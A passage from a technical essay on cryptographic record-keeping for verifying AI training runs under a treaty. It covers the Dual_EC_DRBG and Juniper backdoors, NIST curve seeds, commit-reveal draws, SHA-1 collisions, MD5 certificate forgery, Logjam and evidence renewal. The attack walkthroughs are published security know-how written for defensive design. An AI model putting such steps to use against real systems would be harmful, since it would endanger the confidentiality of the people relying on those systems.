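
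A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more reliable. The original version let users mix fresh input, such as the time, into the state before each request. This often blocked the attack, because the next state depended on something that the attacker's calculation left out. The revision added one more state update at the end of each request, so an attacker could compute the updated state and then had only to guess the fresh input. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have done the same.

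In September 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Three months later, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014, saying that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and did not mind if others chose different points. Nobody has published $d$, so the considerable evidence for a deliberate back door consists of documents and conduct.

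NIST advised against the generator as soon as the reports appeared. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it completed the revision in 2015. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014), an outside review, found several procedural weaknesses. It recommended more in-house experts and open competitions, and insisted that NIST be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Kelsey's notes on an early draft show why expertise mattered. He had asked someone from the NSA to check the section on Dual_EC_DRBG because it was at the limit of his competence.

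### Juniper's second generator

Someone who distrusts Dual_EC_DRBG but has to include it might hide its output behind a second generator. Juniper Networks tried this in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. In 2013 the company told customers that it used its own $Q$, and that the output of Dual_EC_DRBG served only as input to an older generator called X9.31. With this design, an attacker would never see the raw output that the attack needs.

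Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that X9.31 never ran. The main routine was supposed to fill a 32-byte buffer with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, until a counter passed 31. But it first called another routine to refresh the X9.31 seed, and that routine used the same buffer and counter. It put 32 bytes of Dual_EC_DRBG output in the buffer, copied them to the seed, and left the counter at 32. Because the counter had already passed 31, the main routine skipped its loop and returned the buffer with the Dual_EC_DRBG output still in it.

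Other changes in the same 2008 release turned this error into a way to read customers' traffic:

| Change in ScreenOS 6.2 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG replaced the system's own source of seeds for X9.31 | An attacker who knew $d$ for Juniper's $Q$ had something to attack |
| X9.31 got a new seed at every call instead of every 10,000 calls | The faulty path ran every time |
| The counter and buffer became shared | Raw Dual_EC_DRBG output left the generator |
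| The random number sent openly at the start of a connection grew from 20 to 32 bytes | The attacker saw enough output to recover the state |
| The device prepared these public numbers in advance | It often generated them before the secret key, so one recorded connection was enough |

Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a $Q$ for which they knew $d$, and decrypted connections using only the recorded traffic. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers had made all the changes in the table. They could not establish how Juniper had generated its $Q$ or whether anyone knew the matching $d$.

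In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced $Q$ with another point. The only other change the generator needed was a matching test value. Whoever knew $d$ for the new point, presumably the intruder, could then read the traffic. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. Its first repair restored the old $Q$, and it did not promise to remove Dual_EC_DRBG until the press covered the researchers' findings. The published analysis does not identify the intruder.

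This failure is worrying for anyone who relies on a combiner because everything looked normal. Juniper had followed the usual advice to mask a doubtful generator, and X9.31 would have blocked this attack if it had run. The output looked random to anyone who did not know $d$, so no statistical test could reveal that the second component was missing. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS also missed the error. Testing each generator separately cannot reveal it, but a test of the whole combination probably would have. Such a test gives the device fixed seeds and compares its output with that of an independently written program.

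The design was also weaker than a robust combiner. X9.31 took its key and seed from Dual_EC_DRBG, so someone who knew the state of Dual_EC_DRBG could have reproduced X9.31's output by guessing only a clock value. XORing the output of Dual_EC_DRBG with that of an independently seeded generator would have avoided this problem.

Checkoway and colleagues also suggest that software hash random numbers before publishing them and use separate generators for public numbers and secret keys. In the training-run check, separate generators would keep an opened commitment from endangering the chip's private key.

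### Explaining a constant

The designers could easily have removed the suspicion about $Q$ by deriving it from the hash of a published sentence, like the second point in Pedersen's commitments. They would then not have known $d$, and trying a million sentences would have gained them nothing. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a fresh random $Q$ for every copy of the generator and dropping about half of each output, which would leave too many missing bits for a search to recover.

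The curves themselves are harder to justify. For each of the standard curves used with ECDSA, the NSA hashed a 20-byte seed with SHA-1 and derived one of the curve's coefficients from the result. Standards described such curves as generated "verifiably at random", but the seed was arbitrary, as Valsorda noted when he offered a reward for an explanation of it. Anyone can check that a curve came from its seed, but this doesn't rule out that the NSA tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

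Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds for the 2000 standard without explanation. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words. People searched for the phrase for years.

In October 2026 an internal version of Claude took under half an hour to find that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from drand48, an ordinary generator found on many computers, started from the clock. Earlier searchers had been looking for the wrong thing. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, nobody had told Claude about the joke. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds with his own program. The seed for P-256, the most widely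 used of the curves, is the 1,842nd candidate from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This explanation leaves little room for manipulation. Valsorda assumes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which gives roughly $2^{30}$ choices. A known proposal for how the agency might have found a secretly weak curve needed $2^{70}$. With only $2^{30}$ choices, the NSA could have expected to find a weak curve only if at least one curve in a billion was weak, and public researchers would have had to miss such a common flaw for decades. The NSA skipped about half of the seeds that seem to meet its criteria, for reasons that remain unexplained.

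Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that the missing explanation eroded trust in the curves, even though it turned out to be harmless. A one-page note in 1997 would have prevented that loss of trust. But a well-documented origin rules out only a planted weakness. Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over their main rival in October, less than two months before he came to doubt 256-bit curves in general.

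Designers who want to avoid suspicion often use **nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers**, constants from a source that leaves little apparent choice, such as the digits of $\pi$. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) examines how much a dishonest authority could still manipulate the choice of curve. In its model, the authority may publish any curve with supporting data, such as a seed, as long as the data pass whatever test the public applies, so it can search among all the curves that would pass.

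Even a test that looks strict leaves a curve's designer many options. Suppose the public would accept any of 16 famous constants, eight hash functions, eight ways of writing the constant as bits, eight ways of numbering the attempts, and eight rules for which curves to reject. The designer could then choose among $16 \times 8^4 = 65{,}536$ natural-looking procedures. If one curve in 10,000 had a secret weakness, about six or seven of these procedures would produce a weak curve, and the designer could plausibly justify any of them.

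Two states that need a new constant can avoid this by agreeing on every detail of the procedure before drawing the random input. The designer can no longer search because the input does not exist yet. The states still have to produce a random number that neither controls, which spot checks also require.

### XOR and the last contributor

If several sources each supply a string of bits, the XOR of the strings is perfectly random as long as one string is uniformly random and independent of the rest. The other sources may be biased, predictable or under an enemy's control. Let $c$ be the XOR of the other strings. For any result $z$, exactly one value of the uniform string produces it, namely $z \oplus c$. Because the uniform string is independent of $c$, all its values are equally likely whatever $c$ is, so all results are equally likely too.

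Independence is the condition that tends to fail. Suppose the verifier announces 1010 and the prover wants the result to be 0111. The prover sends $1010 \oplus 0111 = 1101$, and the XOR of the two strings is 0111. The verifier's string was random, but the prover's string depended on it. A malicious hardware generator on a chip can likewise cancel the other sources' contributions if it can read the memory that holds them.

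Hashing the strings together, as $H(x \,\|\, y)$, stops the last contributor from choosing the exact result, but this hardly helps in a spot check. If 1% of the segments are faked, a random list of 300 segments has about a 1 in 20 chance of missing every fake. A prover who sees $x$ first can try different values of $y$ until it finds such a list, which takes about 20 attempts.

The same search would defeat a shortcut in which the prover derives the list from its own Merkle root, as in the Fiat–Shamir method. The prover could keep changing an irrelevant byte in one record and recomputing the root until it got a favorable list. If the prover could make $2^{80}$ attempts, the verifier would need to open about 6,900 segments instead of 300 to hold the prover's chance of success to about one in a million.

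### Commit, then reveal

The two sides can remove the last contributor's advantage by committing to their numbers before either reveals one:

1. The prover hands over the signed Merkle root, which fixes the records.
2. The prover picks a random number $x$ and the verifier picks $y$. Each sends the other a commitment to its number.
3. The prover opens its commitment and reveals $x$.
4. The verifier opens its commitment and reveals $y$.
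5. Both compute $x \oplus y$, hash it together with the counters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turn each hash into a segment number until they have 300 different ones.

If the commitments are hiding and binding, the list is random as long as at least one side chose its number honestly. This protects the verifier from a prover who wants to keep its fakes from being drawn, and the prover from a verifier who wants to inspect the most valuable segments.

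Each commitment should also include its sender's name. Otherwise the verifier could send back a copy of the prover's commitment without knowing $x$, then repeat the prover's opening in step 4. Since $x \oplus x = 0$, the draw would always produce the same list, which the verifier would know beforehand.

### Refusing to reveal

Whoever opens last learns the result before the other side and can refuse to go on. If the prover opened last and saw one of its fakes on the list, it could report a broken computer and ask for a new draw. With 1% faked, the prover has a 4.9% chance of escaping a single draw, and one permitted repeat raises that to 9.6%. If repeats were unlimited, the prover would escape after about 20 draws on average.

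This is why the prover opens first in the procedure above. A prover who refuses at that point does so without knowing the list. The verifier can still abandon a draw it dislikes, but gains much less. A list of 300 segments drawn from a million includes any particular segment 0.03% of the time, so a verifier that wanted to see one particular segment would have to abandon about 3,300 draws on average, and the prover would notice long before that.

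A better protocol cannot remove the problem entirely. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any two-party coin toss with $r$ rounds of messages, one party can bias the result by an amount at least proportional to $1/r$. He assumed that a party must settle on a result even if the other quits, so each party has a fallback value for the coin at every stage.

The two fallback values are independent before the first message and agree half the time, but they always agree after the last message. Some message in between must therefore make agreement noticeably more likely. When it does, one party knows something about the outcome that the other's fallback value does not yet reflect. That party can bias the result by quitting at that point whenever the outcome looks unfavorable. Adding rounds reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it.

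If one side quits, a treaty can depart from Cleve's assumption by leaving the draw without a result and treating the refusal as a breach. Genuine breakdowns happen, so the rules should limit how many are allowed and require each side to deposit a sealed copy of its number with a third party. Three contributors can instead back up their numbers among themselves. Each splits its number into three shares, using points on a line, so that any two parties can recover the number of one that quits. At least two of the three must then be honest, because two dishonest parties could read the third's number early.

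Another option is a delay function, a calculation that takes, say, an hour even on the fastest hardware but whose result others can check quickly. If the list comes from such a calculation and both sides have to reveal within ten minutes, neither side can know the list when it decides whether to reveal. The best-known delay functions rely on factoring or similar problems being hard, so a large quantum computer could remove the delay.

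### Public beacons

A **randomness beacon** publishes new random numbers at fixed times. NIST designed one that outputs 512 bits every minute, signs them and links each output to the previous one by a hash. The states could agree in advance to use the output from a particular minute as a third contribution, $z$, and compute $x \oplus y \oplus z$.

The beacon contributes a value that outsiders can check. Without it, the two sides could secretly agree on $x$ and $y$ to stage an inspection that passes, and other members of the treaty could not tell. The beacon makes this collusion much harder because it publishes its number after the prover has handed over its root.

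The states should not rely on the beacon alone, because its operator may know the number early or choose it. A rival of the United States would be unlikely to trust a NIST beacon after Dual_EC_DRBG. Both commitments should therefore stay sealed until the beacon publishes its number. If the operator colludes with the verifier, they know $y$ and $z$, but the prover's $x$ still makes the list random.

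Some beacons divide the operator's role among several organizations. Drand is run by companies, universities and other institutions, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value, so no single member can predict or alter it. But each value is a signature under a shared elliptic-curve key, so someone who could break that curve could compute all future values. A beacon of this kind should therefore be only one of several inputs to the random numbers.

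Delegations that meet in person can also use dice instead of a generator. Valsorda points out that a roll of 20 dice carries about 52 random bits, so 50 dice give about 129. Each delegation could bring its own dice, roll them under a cover and uncover them at the same moment as the other. The covers replace the commitments, and neither side has to trust the other's algorithm, as long as its own dice are fair and nobody can see under its cover.

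## SHA-1's deprecation and records that must last decades

A fair draw of segments is useful only if the prover can open each segment in just one way. The training-run check relies on a hash function to ensure this, and the draw may take place twenty years after the hashing. SHA-1 was once the most common hash function on the internet. Its first published collision came after 22 years, and its users are still replacing it.

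### How SHA-1 failed

SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so finding a collision should take about $2^{80}$ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that would take about $2^{69}$ steps, some 2,000 times fewer. Nobody carried out their attack, but others kept improving it. In February 2017, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 value. This collision, known as SHAttered, took about $2^{63}$ steps, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor core plus 110 years on one graphics processor. The work was spread over many machines.

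The work needed to find a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two messages begin with prefixes given in advance, fell even faster. In 2016 the best known method took $2^{77}$ steps. Git's documentation lists an attack of $2^{68}$ steps for 2019 and one of $2^{63}$ for 2020. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin carried out the 2020 attack in two months on 900 rented graphics processors. Better mathematics, rather than faster machines, had cut the number of steps by a factor of about 16,000 in four years.

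NIST says SHA-1 has been in use as a federal standard since 1995. According to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022), the agency deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for most signatures in 2013. NIST plans to end all use of SHA-1 for protecting data by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the first attack.

| Year | Attacks | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | | SHA-1 becomes a US standard |
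| 2005 | Collision attack on paper, $2^{69}$ steps | Git starts out with SHA-1 |
| 2011–2013 | | NIST deprecates it, then disallows it for most signatures |
| 2014 | | Certificate authorities agree to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
| 2017 | First collision, $2^{63}$ steps | Chrome and Firefox stop accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision, $2^{63}$ steps | |
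| 2026 | | Deadline for revoking the remaining SHA-1 certificates of subordinate authorities |
| 2030 | | NIST's final withdrawal date |

The browsers acted within weeks of the first public collision, but twelve years after the warning. Dickson (2026), in *Voting Period Begins*, reported that unexpired SHA-1 certificates still existed for subordinate authorities, which issue certificates on behalf of larger ones. Some authorities were also still using SHA-1 to sign their lists of revoked certificates. Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*, announced that all 26 certificate issuers that voted in January 2026 had agreed to end both practices by 15 September.

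Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, has moved more slowly. It uses SHA-1 to compute a name for every file and every version. Help Net Security's *Git 2.51* explains that replacing the hash function therefore affects nearly every part of the system. Work on Git began in April 2005, two months after Wang's team announced its attack.

Git still used SHA-1 by default in October 2026. Version 2.56 had come out on 28 September, according to *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (Nayak, 2026), and version 3.0, still in preparation, is to use SHA-256 by default for new repositories. Git's developers have no plan to deprecate the SHA-1 format. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, carlson (2025) estimated that making the two formats work together would take 200 to 400 code changes, of which about 100 were done by then. Michal (2025) noted in the same discussion that GitHub, the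 largest host of Git repositories, rejected the SHA-256 format. In *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, Chacon (2026) considers the change expensive and valueless.

Chacon may be right about colleagues who trust each other's code, especially since Git already rejects files that show traces of the known attacks. Under a treaty, however, the author of the code is the suspect. If a training log identified its code only by a Git name, that part of the record would depend on SHA-1, even if the prover hashed the log itself with SHA-256. The log should therefore include a separate hash of the code files.

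### What each attack lets a prover do

An ordinary collision gives two files that are identical except for a short stretch of random-looking bytes, which the attacker cannot choose freely. The two SHAttered PDFs use such a collision to display different pictures. Each file contains both pictures, and the differing bytes determine which one the viewer displays. A prover could similarly write a log that contains two lists of training data and a byte that selects one of them, but an inspector who read the raw file would find both lists.

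A chosen-prefix collision between a true log and an innocent one requires adding only a few hundred random-looking bytes to each, and neither file contains any trace of the other. The extra bytes would stand out in a plain text log but not in a compressed image, so the treaty's record formats should leave as little room as possible for arbitrary data.

A **second preimage** is a different input with the same hash as a given record. Anyone able to find one could replace a record that the prover had honestly committed to.

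| Attack | When the prover must prepare it | What the prover can do | Steps for MD5 | Steps for SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Before committing | Show either of two nearly identical files | $2^{16}$ | $2^{61}$ |
| Chosen-prefix collision | Before committing | Show either of two unrelated logs | $2^{39}$ | $2^{63}$ |
| Second preimage | At any time | Replace an honestly committed record | No practical attack | No practical attack |

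The hash function therefore has to resist collisions on the day of the commitment. A collision attack that the prover learns later does not let it replace records it has already committed to. If a government handed over a SHA-1 value in 2000, that value still binds it to the original record today, as long as others can prove the date and the government did not have a secret collision attack at the time.

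### MD5 forgeries and Flame

Two forgeries with MD5 show that neither condition is safe to assume. Wang and her colleagues published MD5 collisions in 2004, but several certificate authorities went on signing with MD5. In 2008, Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues exploited this to obtain an authority's powers:

1. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was for an ordinary website, and the other let its owner issue certificates for any website.
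2. They bought the ordinary certificate from an authority that still used MD5.
3. They copied the authority's signature to the other certificate, for which it was equally valid.

The researchers had to predict everything the authority would write in the certificate, including its serial number and time of issue. They could do this because the authority numbered its certificates in sequence and took a predictable six seconds to issue each one. The collision search took about a day on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

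Certificate authorities now use random serial numbers that applicants cannot predict. This defense works because the authority writes the final text itself. It would be weaker in the training-run check, where the prover hashes secret records. The verifier could supply a random number for the prover to include, but the prover could start searching for a collision as soon as it knew the number. A short deadline would limit the search without preventing it.

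In 2012, researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread as a fake Windows update with a forged Microsoft certificate. Its makers had obtained the certificate's signature from a Microsoft licensing service that was still using MD5 more than a year after the 2008 demonstration. Stevens examined the certificate and found that they had used an unpublished chosen-prefix method. The *Washington Post* reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. An arbitrator therefore cannot assume that a government became able to find collisions only when the first paper appeared.

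### Renewing old evidence

To prove the date of a record, its owner can get a **timestamp**, a signed statement by an outside authority that a hash value existed at a certain time. If a timestamp shows that a chip's signature existed in 2027, the signature remains good evidence even if someone learns to forge such signatures in 2045. But the timestamp is also signed, so it too can become forgeable.

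Gondrom (2007), in *RFC 4998*, describes the standard solution, which is to cover the old timestamp with a new one before the old one fails. To save work, an archive can arrange the hashes of many records in a Merkle tree and request a timestamp only for the root. Brandner and Hunter (2004), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft of the same standard, distinguish two kinds of renewal:

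- **Timestamp renewal:** the archive hashes the old timestamp and has an authority timestamp the result. This is enough if the old signature algorithm is weakening or a certificate is about to expire.
- **Hash renewal:** the archive hashes the original data again with a new function. This is necessary if the old hash function is weakening.

In a hash renewal, the new hash covers the old evidence as well. Let $d$ be a record, $E$ its old timestamps and its path in the old tree, and $H_2$ the new function. The new leaf is then

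$$H_2\big(H_2(d)\,\|\,H_2(E)\big)$$

Putting the old hash value $H_1(d)$ under a new timestamp would not be enough. If someone later found a second preimage for $H_1$, the substitute record would have the same hash value, so the new timestamp would cover it too. In Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptographic library, hash renewal therefore requires the data but timestamp renewal does not, according to the documentation page *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*. Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom (2011) adapted the method to XML in *Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)*.

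The auditor also needs software for the old algorithms. NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available after 2030 for data protected earlier, and its current signature standard retains DSA, an older algorithm, only for verifying existing signatures. A treaty archive should store its own copies of the specifications and test examples.

States can also establish a date without relying on a signature. The company Surety has printed a hash value in the *New York Times* every week since 1995, and nobody could alter every library copy. A Merkle root is 32 bytes, so the parties could publish theirs or deposit it with a dozen other governments.

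### When only the prover holds the data

RFC 4998 is designed for an archive that has the data. Under an AI agreement, only the prover has the unopened records, so only the prover can hash them again, and the verifier cannot see what goes into the new tree. The hashing is easy. If a run left 1,000 checkpoints of two terabytes each, a system reading ten gigabytes a second would rehash them in just over two days.

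The prover could give a zero-knowledge proof that the old and new trees contain the same records, but for this much data the proof would have to cover about 30 trillion 64-byte blocks. It is simpler to postpone the check until the audit:

1. For each segment, the prover makes a new commitment to the record, the random number from the old commitment, and the path to the old root.
2. The prover builds a new tree from these commitments and hands over its root, which outside authorities timestamp.
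3. At the audit, the prover opens the new commitment for each segment drawn. The verifier checks that everything inside it also matches the old root.

To use the renewal to swap a record, the prover would need a second preimage by the day of the renewal, because the new commitment fixes the record and the whole old path. A complete failure of the old function the following year would not help the prover.

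The prover could still sabotage the renewal by losing records, or by putting garbage in the new tree and blaming a faulty disk. Opening 300 segments during the renewal would probably reveal this if it affected 1% of all segments. Smaller losses could escape notice until the audit, so the agreement should count a segment that the prover cannot open as a failed check. Otherwise a guilty prover would have an incentive to lose records.

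### A record from 2027

Suppose the prover commits to a run with SHA-256 in 2027 and faces an audit in 2047. MD5, published in 1992, lasted 12 years before its first collision. If SHA-256 lasted another 12 years from 2027, collisions would appear in 2039, eight years before the audit. This assumption is pessimistic, since SHA-256 has already withstood 25 years of public study.

| Year | Event | Action |
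|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The prover commits the run | Several authorities timestamp the root and the chip signatures |
| 2034 | The certificates behind the timestamps are about to expire | Timestamp renewal, without the prover's data |
| 2036 | Researchers publish a collision attack on paper | The states choose a new hash function |
| 2038 | | Hash renewal by the prover, with 300 segments opened as a check |
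| 2039 | Someone finds a SHA-256 collision | No further action for the 2027 run |
| 2043 | The timestamps' signature algorithm weakens | Timestamp renewal with a new algorithm |
| 2047 | Audit | The verifier checks the drawn segments against both roots, and every timestamp in the chain |

The record would probably survive even if the states missed the 2038 hash renewal, because collisions found in 2039 cannot be used to alter a record from 2027. That would require a second preimage, and finding one has never become practical for MD5 or SHA-1. Missing a timestamp renewal would be more dangerous. Once anyone could forge the 2034 timestamps, an arbitrator could no longer distinguish a 2027 root from one that the prover or the verifier invented later, unless enough independent copies existed.

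### What a second hash would have changed

Renewal does not help if the prover already had a secret collision attack in 2027. The prover could have committed to two records with the same hash, then renewed whichever version suited it in 2038. Using a second hash function from the start would prevent this unless the prover could make the same two records collide under both functions. An arbitrator would also have less need to ask what the prover's intelligence service knew in 2027.

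A second hash also gives the states more time to react. If a government had hashed new records with both MD5 and SHA-1 from 1995, it could have continued after the MD5 collisions of 2004 until about 2017, when SHA-1 was broken as well. That is 13 extra years, even though the two functions were a poor pair because both derive from the same earlier design.

But the government would still have had to replace both functions eventually. States using a newer pair would be in the same position after the first failure, because their records would then depend on one function. The extra time is most valuable if a break comes without the long warning that preceded SHA-1's break, as might happen with attacks found by AI models. Signatures and timestamps would need renewing on their own schedule in any case.

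### Replacing algorithms without weakening them

NIST (2025) defines **algorithm agility** as the ability to replace algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and continued operation. While preparing its December 2025 guidance, *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), NIST warned that a typical transition is expensive and slow, disrupts operations and leaves some systems unable to communicate with others.

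As MD5 in TLS 1.2 showed, agility is dangerous if the parties can choose a different algorithm each time. In a **downgrade attack**, an attacker makes them choose a weak one that both still support. The Logjam attack of 2015 worked against websites that still accepted 512-bit Diffie–Hellman keys, a relic of American export rules from the 1990s:

1. A browser asks for a normal key exchange. The attacker, who sits between the browser and the website, changes this to a request for the weak version.
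2. The website answers with weak parameters and signs them, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the chosen version.
3. The attacker changes the name back, and the browser accepts the weak parameters as normal ones.
4. The attacker computes the secret key and forges the message that is supposed to confirm that both sides saw the same exchange.

After a week of preparation for a common set of parameters, step 4 took about a minute per connection. TLS 1.3 removed the weak options and has the website sign a record of the whole exchange, including what the browser offered.

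At the other extreme, a protocol can allow only one set of algorithms. WireGuard, a program for encrypted connections, does this, so devices don't negotiate which algorithms to use. If one of its algorithms failed, everyone would have to move to a new version of the protocol. That is hard for the parties to a treaty if the algorithms are built into chips, or if every change requires a new round of ratification.

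A treaty could combine the two approaches with a numbered list of permitted suites in a technical annex. Each suite would have a first and a last date for new records, and the chips would sign the suite's number along with the record. A prover couldn't then ask to use the old suite in 2040 by claiming that some of its chips were too old for the new one. The treaty should also make it easier to retire a suite than to add one. For example, either state might be allowed to retire a suite with a year's notice, as long as at least one other remained. Otherwise a state that had found a weakness in a suite could veto replacing it.

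### Signed data in nuclear monitoring

Nuclear monitoring offers real examples of signed treaty data. The network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 stations that listen for explosions or sample the air, and a host country might want to alter its own station's data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, recommended public-key methods for this kind of multilateral monitoring. With a shared secret key, any country that could check a message could also forge one.

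*Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, reports that the network adopted DSA signatures with SHA-1 in 1999. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes a system that began in the same year for an unnamed monitoring body that closely resembles this one. Several governments preferred DSA to RSA because they did not want to help spread encryption technology, and a DSA key can only sign, while an RSA key can also encrypt. The designers briefly considered a mixture of algorithms but expected it to cause problems.

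The designers' choices made later changes harder. The format for continuous data reserved 40 bytes for each signature, exactly the size of a DSA signature with SHA-1. ECDSA on a 256-bit curve needs 64 bytes, and post-quantum signatures need far more. The keys were meant to last at least five years. The designers had not fully worked out how to replace them, but assumed better technology would be available by then.

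The replacement took much longer than five years. Miljanovic and colleagues report that the treaty organization's staff proposed moving to ECDSA in stages because SHA-1 and 1,024-bit keys were no longer adequate. In 2018, 13 years after the first attack on SHA-1, the staff tested ECDSA at stations in countries including Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The manufacturer of their signing hardware had announced the end of the product line, so they also had to add support for another device, which cost €56 compared with more than €1,000 for the old one. Slides from Sandia, *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), already list ECDSA with SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, so some stations may have switched earlier.

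The network's data center does not use data with invalid signatures to detect events, according to the same slides. A badly managed change of algorithm could therefore have the same effect as switching off a station. The network will need to change algorithms at least once more, to post-quantum signatures. Some of the work is still manual, and in April 2026 the organization held a training course for the people who generate station keys and install certificates. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar warn in *The development of a long term strategy* that delays in renewing aging stations could compromise the authentication of data.

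Nuclear safeguards are inspections that check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes four generations of a Sandia safeguards device that seals containers and reports when someone opens them. The first generation shared secret keys with the inspectors, partly to save battery power. The second creates its own private signing key, which never leaves the device. In the third, an authority under the inspectors' control also signs the device's public key, so that the plant operator cannot substitute another. The fourth replaces its encryption keys regularly. If anyone tampers with a device, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key that the inspectors recognize. A later study by Argonne and Sandia researchers, *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications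 For International Safeguards*, examined whether quantum computers could break the encryption prescribed for International Atomic Energy Agency equipment.

The test-ban network also sends its data to national data centers in many countries, which check the signatures themselves. If someone forged a 2018 record in 2040, the forgery would contradict the copies those countries had kept. An AI agreement could partly copy this safeguard. A prover would never share its training records so widely, but it could send their roots to just as many places.

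## How independent the combined algorithms are

A second hash function gives the states extra time only if it survives whatever broke the first. A (1,2)-robust combiner is provably secure as long as one of its two components is, but the proof doesn't establish how likely it is that at least one will remain secure. That likelihood depends on which attacks people discover and whether one discovery would break both components.

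### The odds of a joint failure

Suppose two algorithms each have a 5% chance of failing within twenty years. If the failures are independent, both algorithms fail with a probability of $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%. Now suppose that a fifth of each algorithm's failures come from a cause that breaks the other one too. The shared cause then has a probability of 1%, and each algorithm has a 4% chance of failing on its own. Both fail if the shared cause occurs or if two separate failures coincide, which gives

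$$0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0116$$

or about 1.2%. In general, if $p$ is each algorithm's chance of failure and $\beta$ is the shared fraction,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

Engineers call this the beta-factor model and use it for backup equipment in nuclear power plants. With $p = 5\%$ it gives:

| Shared fraction $\beta$ | Chance that both fail | Compared with independent failures |
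|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.30% | 1.2 times |
| 5% | 0.48% | 1.9 times |
| 20% | 1.16% | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 2.56% | 10 times |
| 100% | 5% | 20 times |

The term $\beta p$ also limits how much additional algorithms help. If failures were independent, a third algorithm would reduce the chance of total failure from 0.25% to about 0.01%. If a fifth of the failures come from a cause that breaks all three, the third algorithm only reduces the chance from 1.16% to 1.01%. The states would do better to keep two algorithms and replace one with something less similar to the other. If that lowered the shared fraction to 5%, the chance would fall to 0.48%.

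These percentages are only illustrations. Nobody can measure $\beta$ for cryptographic algorithms, because too few widely used ones have failed. Software engineers have measured something similar for computer programs.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Once every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

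Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But students who had worked separately made mistakes on the same awkward cases. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on each of two inputs.

In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the average pair failed together on about 13. A second program would therefore have helped a lot, but if failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on less than one input. The formula's shared fraction was only about 2%, but even that made a large difference because the programs rarely failed. The same would be true of good cryptographic algorithms.

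The 2% figure does not carry over to cryptography. The students all solved one problem, while lattice-based and hash-based signatures rest on different problems and should have fewer weaknesses in common. But Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, while an attacker searches for weak points, and a single discovery can break an algorithm for everyone who uses it. Their finding that separate teams do not guarantee independence still applies. Cryptographers learn from the same textbooks and test new designs with the same known attacks, so they may all overlook the same new attack.

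### Where two algorithms can overlap

Two algorithms can share much more than their mathematics:

| Level | Example of an overlap | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RSA and elliptic curves, or ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Choose different hard problems |
| Internal parts | ML-DSA and one version of SLH-DSA use the same hash function | Choose the other version |
| Proof methods | Two proof systems rely on Fiat–Shamir | Let the verifier ask the questions |
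| Standards body | NIST selected both, as it once did Dual_EC_DRBG | Have each state review both |
| Code library | One team wrote the software for both | Use separate teams and devices |
| Random numbers | One generator supplies both keys | Combine independent generators |
| Key storage | One chip holds both private keys | Use two chips from different makers |
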